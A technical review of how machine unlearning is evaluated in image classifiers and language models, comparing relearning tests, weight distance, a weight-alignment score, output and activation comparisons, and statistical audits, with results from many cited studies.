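In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) ran relearning tests on image classifiers. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and unlearned 500 of the 50,000 training images, either all from the airplane class or from every class. They chose atypical images, which a model usually misclassifies unless it has trained on them.

A model retrained without the atypical airplanes classified slightly under half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods brought accuracy on the forget set down to around 50%. The researchers then trained each model further on the retain set alone. The retrained model's accuracy on the forget set stayed the same, but the accuracy of some unlearned models rose to nearly 100% without their seeing the forgotten images again. These included models unlearned with random labels and with SCRUB, which pushes a model's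 predictions on the forget set away from the original model's. Their weights must still have held information about the forgotten images.

A simple membership inference attack had not detected this. Its accuracy was 51.6% on the SCRUB model and 52.2% on the retrained one, where guessing gives 50%. Recovery was weaker with new images than with the retain set, so the examples the model had already trained on were especially good at bringing back the forgotten ones.

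### Distance as a predictor

Siddiqui and colleagues then measured how far each method had moved the model from the original. The methods whose models recovered almost completely had moved them least. Two methods that penalise large weights while training on the retain set had moved their models further, and those models resisted recovery better.

The researchers also tested linear mode connectivity. Accuracy dropped sharply along the straight line between the weights of the original and retrained models, although both started from the same initial weights. It also dropped on the way to the more resistant unlearned models, but not on the way to the SCRUB model. Distance predicted resistance more reliably than connectivity did. One method trained the model to have a high loss halfway to the original, which created a large barrier but little distance, and it was less resistant than methods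 that moved the weights further. The evidence for both predictors is how about a dozen methods rank in plots, without a correlation coefficient.

The researchers built two methods on this finding. Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then trains on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set with an extra term that rewards distance from the original model. The next table compares Weight Distortion with Catastrophic Forgetting, one of the two penalty methods, on CIFAR-10.

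| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Forget-set accuracy after unlearning | Forget-set accuracy after further training on the retain set | Test accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 1 | 100% | 99.99% | 93.7% |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

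Weight Distortion gains most of its resistance in one epoch, but its forget-set accuracy still rises by 13 to 18 points and its test accuracy is about three points lower. Across all methods, the most resistant models had the lowest test accuracy. Weight Dist Reg lost its resistance on the larger ResNet-34, where the researchers reused the ResNet-18 settings. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, it left forget-set accuracy at 84%, compared with 68% for the retrained model, so it had not forgotten much to begin with.

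Neither new method uses the forget set. The noise alone moves ResNet-18's 11 million weights a distance of about 66, which damages everything the model has learned. The training that follows restores only what the model can learn from the retain set. Certified methods for neural networks also combine noise with training on the retain set. The resistance may therefore come from this partial retraining, and the distance may be a by-product.

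*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) provides related evidence from language models. In its experiment, a new network learned, starting from random weights, to copy the behaviour of an unlearned model. The copy behaved the same way but relearned the forgotten data much more slowly, so the difference must lie in the weights. But the new network was far from the original model and had also never been fitted to the forgotten data, and the experiment does not separate these two possible causes.

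### Which weights move

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested the distance claim on language models, mainly with TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors. They measured knowledge by extraction strength, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model needs less of an answer as a prompt to complete the rest. Recovery is the rise in extraction strength after further training on the retain set, the forget set or both.

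On a Llama model with 3 billion weights, Selective Pruning, which removes neurons that are more active on the forget set, moved the model a distance of 191.9 from the original, and its average recovery was 0.204. Negative Preference Optimization moved the model only 1.5, and its recovery was 0.106.

Chen and colleagues propose a score that depends on where the change falls. Let $x_f$ and $x_r$ be the strength of a weight's input on forget-set and retain-set text. The weight's importance to each is

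$$F = |w|\,\frac{x_f}{x_r}, \qquad R = |w|\,\frac{x_r}{x_f}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $D$ is the list of squared changes to all the weights, the alignment score is

$$\cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

The score is high when the method changed mainly the weights that matter to the forget set and left those that matter to the retain set unchanged.

Suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1. The first weight's input has strength 3 on forget text and 1 on retain text, and the second weight's input has the reverse. Then $F$ is (3, 1/3) and $R$ is (1/3, 3). Setting either weight to 0 gives a distance of 1, but the score is 0.88 for the first weight and −0.88 for the second. Setting both to 0 increases the distance to 1.41 and gives a score of 0.

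The score should predict resistance to further training because a weight's gradient includes its input as a factor. If the input is 0 on all retain-set text, training on the retain set never moves that weight, so a change made to it survives. For the same reason, SGD doesn't change the weights on MNIST's black corner pixels. The argument is weaker when further training includes the forget set, which activates those inputs again.

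Chen and colleagues also built a pruning method, Forget-Retain Pruning, on this principle. They compared it with Selective Pruning at nearly equal distances on a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Recovery was 0.079 for their method at a distance of 89.1, compared with 0.173 for Selective Pruning at 86.3. At larger distances, it was 0.049 for their method at 122.8 and 0.144 for Selective Pruning at 120.1. This is good evidence that distance alone does not determine resistance, although their method also damaged the model's other abilities more, with a utility score of 0.366 at the larger distance, compared with 0.499 for Selective Pruning.

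### How well the score ranks models

Chen and colleagues used the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, to test how well the alignment score and distance predict recovery. It is −1 if the models with higher values of the predictor always recovered less. Across 30 unlearned models, it was −0.78 for the alignment score and −0.36 for distance. Without the six models made by their own method, it was −0.74 for the alignment score and −0.10 for distance. With those six still excluded, the correlation for distance on the 3-billion-weight model was +0.13, so greater distance went with slightly more recovery.

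The paper's printed values for each model support only part of this. Ranking the 24 remaining models by their printed distances gives −0.10, as reported, but ranking them by their printed alignment scores gives about −0.3, not the reported −0.74. Alignment scores still predict better than distance overall, but the two predict about equally well on the 1-billion-weight model alone.

The alignment score is also wrong for the Selective Pruning example. The paper reports the score multiplied by 100, as 0.941 for Selective Pruning and 0.002 for Negative Preference Optimization, which recovered less. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score separates methods that change selected weights from those that change nearly all weights a little, but ranks methods in the second group only coarsely.

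Linear mode connectivity was even less useful. The loss barrier was zero for all 42 tested models from methods other than Selective Pruning, so it could not rank them.

### Large distances without forgetting

Random noise can move a model far from the original while causing almost no forgetting. Chen and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 to about ten billion weights of a Qwen model, which moved it a distance of 404 from the original. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hacking fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, and further training on the retain set lowered it to 53.5%. A test that measures only recovery would rate this model as highly resistant, although it had almost nothing to recover. Its alignment score was 0.39, compared with 9.20 for Forget-Retain Pruning, because noise affects both kinds of weights equally and the two cosines nearly cancel.

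A model can also seem to resist relearning because unlearning damaged it. On Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, gradient ascent cut accuracy on the hacking questions to 24.3%, about what guessing gives, and further training on the retain set raised it only to 25.4%. But accuracy on general knowledge had fallen from 58.6% to 24.7%, so the model had lost nearly all its knowledge. RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations on the forget set, kept general knowledge at 57.4%, but accuracy on the hacking questions recovered from 27.0% to 42.4%. As a separate check for such damage, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measure how much unlearning changes the size of the model's gradients on different kinds of text. They class an update as globally destructive if this size changes about as much on general text as on text about the subject to be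 removed.

Weights can even move far with almost no change in behaviour. A developer can make $m$ arbitrarily high by rescaling the hidden units of a ReLU network, without unlearning anything. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) uses such symmetries to make it harder for someone with both the original and unlearned models to work out what the developer removed. Its objective rewards distance from the original model while keeping the loss on the retain set roughly constant.

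They also use moves that preserve the outputs only on the retain set, such as changing weights whose input is 0 for every retain example. They added these moves to six unlearning methods, and test accuracy changed by between −1.1 and +0.4 percentage points.

Even when a method removes knowledge, forgetting may not be proportional to distance. Cheng and Amiri tested models along the straight line from an original model to an unlearned one. The first part of that path mainly suppressed word-for-word memory of the text, and deeper forgetting came later. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, trained unlearned language models to behave more like the original on unrelated text. The models' internal activations generally moved back towards the original's, while forgetting stayed about the same. The experiment did not measure weights, but it suggests that some of the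 change an unlearning method makes does not contribute to forgetting.

### When the two distances disagree

Both uses of weight distance take a retrained model as the standard. Verification error compares the weights with those of a retrained model, and researchers justify $m$ by checking whether a model resists relearning as a retrained one does. The TOFU results show how far the two uses can diverge. The next table covers the 1-billion-weight Llama model after it unlearned 10% of the authors.

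| Model | Distance from the original | Distance from the retrained model | Recovery after training on both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 3.3 | not applicable |
| Retrained | 3.3 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Negative Preference Optimization | 1.1 | 2.2 to 4.3 | 0.300 |
| Selective Pruning | 120.1 | at least 116.8 | 0.144 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 111.3 | at least 108.0 | 0.059 |

Chen and colleagues report only the distances from the original model. The limits in the third column follow from the triangle inequality. If two models are 111.3 and 3.3 from a third, they are at least 108 apart.

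Negative Preference Optimization is far better than either pruning method by verification error, but its model recovered the most. Selective Pruning is the best by distance from the original, but it recovered more than twice as much as Forget-Retain Pruning. The retrained model recovered the least, although it is only 3.3 from the original.

The retrained model is so close to the original because both are fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model. The ResNet18 networks that Wei and colleagues retrained from scratch were at a distance of about 142 from their original. A method that imitates retraining should therefore move a model a short way when retraining starts from the same pretrained model and a long way when it starts from scratch, and a developer would have to retrain to find out exactly how far.

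## What can be compared instead of weights?

Comparing outputs instead of weights avoids the problem of permutation symmetry. To account for randomness in training as well, researchers can retrain the model many times and check whether the unlearned model's outputs fall within the range of the retrained models' outputs.

### Outputs of many models

The first NeurIPS unlearning competition, held in late 2023, combined these two ideas. Nearly 1,200 teams tried to remove the influence of some people's photographs from a model that predicts age from faces. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* describes the scoring:

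1. Train many original models on all the data and many retrained models on the retain set, each with its own seed. Apply the unlearning method to the original models.
2. Show one forgotten photograph to every unlearned and every retrained model. Record one number from each, a rescaled version of the probability it gives to the correct answer.
3. Search for the cut-off, or pair of cut-offs, that best separates the unlearned models' numbers from the retrained models' numbers.
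4. Turn the error rates of that rule into an estimate of the ε in (ε, δ)-unlearning, and repeat for every forgotten photograph.

If the rule mistakes a share $a$ of the unlearned models for retrained ones, and a share $b$ of the retrained models for unlearned ones, the estimate is

$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-a}{b},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-b}{a}\right\}$$

With a negligible δ, error rates of 50% give an estimate of 0, since the rule does no better than guessing, and error rates of 10% give 2.2. Each increase of 0.5 in the estimate halves the points a photograph earns. The forgetting score is the average number of points over all forgotten photographs, which the organisers then lowered for any loss of accuracy.

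The number of models limits how large a finite estimate can be. With 512 of each kind, the smallest nonzero error rate is 1/512, so the largest finite estimate is about 6.2.

In the competition, the organisers used 512 retrained models and 512 unlearned versions of one original model. Their later analysis used 1,024 of each, with 20 repetitions. Training new models for every repetition would take 20,480 original and 20,480 retrained models. Reusing the same models across repetitions gave similar scores and the same ranking, but starting from a single original model underrated one leading method. The organisers acknowledge that an approximate method loses its purpose if checking it takes more computation than retraining, unless one check can cover many later deletions.

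Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, needed fewer models, 100 unlearned and 100 retrained. For each input they record the margin, which measures how far a classifier scores the correct class above the others. They compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the margins of the unlearned models and those of the retrained models. This divergence is 0.5 for two bell-shaped distributions with equal spread whose averages are one standard deviation apart.

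They apply this measure to retained and unseen images as well as forgotten ones, which exposes methods that damage the model. A membership inference test can miss such damage, because a classifier that guesses at random treats forgotten and unseen images alike. On this measure, several earlier methods scored worse overall than the unchanged original model.

Georgiev and colleagues also fine-tuned the original model to copy a sample of the retrained models' outputs. It came close to matching those models on other inputs too, with less than 5% of the computation of retraining. They infer that a model with the right outputs lies close to the original in weight space. The verification error of such a model, measured against an independently retrained one, would be about as large as the original model's.

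### What matching outputs can hide

An unlearned model can produce the same outputs as a retrained model and still hold a trace of the forgotten data. Suppose the last hidden layer has three units and the output layer gives the third a weight of zero. On every training image, the unlearned model's first two units match the retrained model's. Its third unit gives 5 for forgotten images and 0 for all others. The outputs are identical, but anyone who can read the activations, the numbers that the hidden units produce, can pick out the forgotten images. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) use a construction of this kind in *Erased, but Not Gone* to prove that matching outputs do not imply matching activations.

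The main argument for comparing weights is that they may keep a trace of the deleted data that doesn't show in the network's outputs. A verification error of 0 would rule out such a trace. But independently trained networks also differ by chance, and at the distances typical between them, the trace would be lost among those differences. Comparing activations is a compromise, since it examines the network's internals without comparing individual weights.

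### Activations of many models

Yong and colleagues removed the airplane class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They trained ten reference models without that class, which took 0.98 GPU-hours in total, and an eleventh as a control. They tested seven unlearning methods on the activations of the last hidden layer.

Their main measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ hold one model's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let $Y$ hold another model's activations on the same images. After subtracting each unit's average,

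$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert}$$

$XX^\top$ is a table of dot products between a model's representations of every pair of images, and CKA is the cosine similarity between the two models' tables. It is 1 if the pattern of similarities among the images is the same in both models.

Reordering the units does not affect CKA, because the dot products between activations stay the same. For example, two images with activations (1, 3) and (2, 0) have a dot product of 2, and swapping the two units gives (3, 1) and (0, 2), whose dot product is still 2. Scaling all units by the same factor does not affect CKA either, but scaling only some of them can. In the original activations, multiplying only the first unit by 10 changes the dot product from 2 to 200, so the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks can still distort CKA.

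The study uses six measures. Two are CKA on forgotten images and CKA on retained images. Two others compare the direction in which unlearning shifts the average activations with the direction in which retraining shifts them. The last two split the activations on forgotten images into the part along the retraining direction and the rest, and compute CKA for each. The last four measures depend on unit order because they subtract one model's activations from another's unit by unit. This probably matters little in the main experiment, since the networks started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100 and so likely kept their units in the same order. The networks in the study's CIFAR-100 tests did not start from pretrained weights, so a poor match of directions there may partly reflect a different unit order.

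To allow for chance, the researchers computed every measure for all 45 pairs of reference models and resampled the models 10,000 times. They counted a method as inconsistent with retraining if it fell outside the reference range in at least 95% of the resamples. The control passed on five measures and was inconclusive on one. Six of the seven unlearning methods failed on all six measures. The seventh, POUR-P, failed on four and was inconclusive on the two measures for retained images.

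| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class | Accuracy on retained classes | CKA, forgotten class | Forgotten class recovered by a new output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.35% | 0.580 | 98.20% |
| Retrained | 0% | 98.74% | 0.800 | 45.14% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 98.98% | 0.517 | 46.02% |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 0% | 97.39% | 0.603 | 70.24% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.36% | 0.627 | 83.38% |
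| Amnesiac unlearning | 0% | 97.87% | 0.087 | 74.68% |

For the last column, the researchers froze each network and trained a new output layer on all the original labels. The retrained network reached 45% on the forgotten class, so a higher figure suggests that an unlearned network still separates that class from the others.

The two kinds of evidence do not always agree. SCRUB's network is less similar to a retrained network than the original model is, as measured by CKA, yet a new output layer recovers no more of the forgotten class from it than from a retrained network. A low CKA therefore shows that a network differs from retrained ones, but not that it retains information about the forgotten class. A relearning test with five forgotten images supports this. Retrained models that regained 90% accuracy on the class took 44 to 48 epochs. Selective Synaptic Dampening took 25 to 35, but amnesiac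 unlearning, which had the lowest CKA in the table, never reached 90%.

The study is also weaker evidence against output comparisons than its title suggests. The methods matched retraining on accuracy but not on every output-based measure. A membership inference attack scored 26.3% on the retrained model, 40.2% on SCRUB and 4.2% on amnesiac unlearning. A comparison of full output distributions, like the one in the competition, might have detected these differences without examining the network's internals.

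*RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) reports a similar gap on ten tabular datasets. It compares each record's activations in the unlearned model with those in a retrained model. The comparison depends on unit order, so the original and retrained models start from the same seed. Four methods passed a membership inference test, but in 10 of 12 conditions forgotten records matched the retrained model less well than retained records did. The differences are small and sensitive to the choice of baseline. In a simpler statistical test, replacing the median of the retained records with their mean cut the number of significant conditions from 12 to 3.

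Representation tests therefore only partly answer the objection. They can detect traces that accuracy does not reveal, but they cover only the layers and inputs the researchers chose, and Yong and colleagues say that passing does not certify complete forgetting. Their results come only from removing whole image classes. Testing the deletion of individual examples would require a new set of retrained models for each forget set.

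### Tests without a retrained model

Some researchers avoid retraining by comparing forgotten examples with other examples inside the unlearned model. Cosma and Finke find each forgotten record's nearest neighbour among the retained records and check whether the two are more similar than is usual among retained records. The comparison uses only one model, so differences in unit order or random seed between models don't affect it. The method assumes that memorisation shows up in these similarities, and it needs the retain set.

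*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs only the unlearned model's activations, the forget set, and two small reference sets, one known to be in the training data and one known not to be. The idea is that examples used in training jointly influence the weights, which makes the model's activations on those examples statistically dependent.

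To measure the link, a set of examples is split into two random halves, and each half gets a table of how similar its examples' activations are to one another. The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion combines the two tables into one number, which is near 0 if they are unrelated. Shuffling one half 200 times gives 200 such numbers. The forget set passes if its numbers are distributed more like those of the unseen reference set than those of the training set. The tables depend only on distances between activations within one model, so reordering the model's units does not change the result.

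The proof does not establish that the link exists. It removes several terms because the two halves are independent draws, but the same step would also remove the term that is supposed to remain. The evidence for the test comes from experiments with retrained models, where the right answer is known. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data removed, sets of 1,000 images gave an F1 score of 0.95, where 1 means no errors. A smaller network, AllCNN, scored 0.66. With sets of 400 images, the scores fell to 0.88 and 0.61, so the test is unsuitable for one person's record.

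Zhang and colleagues also applied the split-half test to the method from *Unrolling SGD*. After that method removed 5,000 images, only 3% of the sets drawn from them looked unseen, compared with 87% after real retraining. This fits the earlier point that adding back a few small gradients barely changes a trained network. Unlearning with random labels did much better, at 84%. But in the relearning tests by Siddiqui and colleagues, a model unlearned this way later regained nearly all of its forgotten images, so passing the split-half test may not mean that the information is gone.

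To test an unlearning method, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, divide the data that might be forgotten into batches. In each run they train on the retain set and a random half of the batches, then unlearn those batches. An auditor who sees only the unlearned model's outputs guesses which batches it had trained on. If the method were perfect, every choice of batches would lead to the same distribution of models, and the auditor could do no better than chance. Success above chance gives a lower bound on ε.

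On a CIFAR-100 classifier with randomly drawn forget sets, the bound was 81.5 for fine-tuning on the retain set and 79.5 for gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning. It was 142.5 for a Hessian-based method whose guarantee holds only for convex losses. Each value covers thousands of images at once, so it may be the sum of a small trace from each image. For the certified method of Koloskova and colleagues, the bound stayed at about 0, even with the guarantee loosened to ε = 100,000. The auditor therefore found no violation, but a weak auditor would also produce a bound near 0.

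The unlearning error likewise needs no retrained model, but these tests differ from it in what they require and what they can judge.

| | Unlearning error | Split-half test | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Settings, weight movement and curvature of the original run | Activations on the forget set and two reference sets | Initial weights, batch order, and the ability to rerun training and unlearning |
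| Extra training runs | None | None | At least 60 |
| What it judges | The training run, whatever the method or deleted data | One unlearned model | An unlearning method |

The audit takes the most computation. For methods without a guarantee, it took 60 runs, 50 to calibrate the auditor and 10 to test it. For certified methods, the auditor scored all 20 ways of choosing three batches out of six, with 50 calibration runs for each, and then made 100 test runs.

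### When no reference model exists

Retraining a large language model from scratch many times is infeasible, and often even retraining it once is. Yoon and colleagues recommend using the strongest reasonable substitute for retraining and stating what it is. For fine-tuning data, the substitute can be a reference model like TOFU's, which is fine-tuned without the forget set, but this does not help with pretraining data.

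*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) used such a reference for models that answer questions about images. Of the 170 unlearned models that still worked well on retained data, 78% were closer to the reference in accuracy than the original model was, but 94% were further from it in activations.

Comparing a model with a good reference can still mislead if researchers test too few inputs. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small language models invented facts, unlearned some of them, and built a reference by repeating the training without those facts. Some unlearned models matched the reference on the wordings used in training, but on new wordings their log-probabilities for the forgotten facts were on average 2.82 higher than for facts they had never learned, a factor of about 17 in probability. Chance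 differences between retrained references were mostly below 0.93.

Yang and Yeung also built a check that needs no reference model. It measures how much a model's scores have changed since before it learned the facts, and compares the change for forgotten facts with the change for invented facts it never saw, using new wordings for both. Across 45 combinations of model and seed, the check always rejected the model that still knew the facts and accepted the reference model 44 times. Passing is weak evidence of unlearning, because only 28% of the unlearned models that passed were as close to the never-learned level as one retrained model is to another. Yang and Yeung then lowered the scores of the forgotten answers by a fixed amount, which hides the answers without removing the knowledge. The altered model passed all of their output tests in 12 of the 45 cases.
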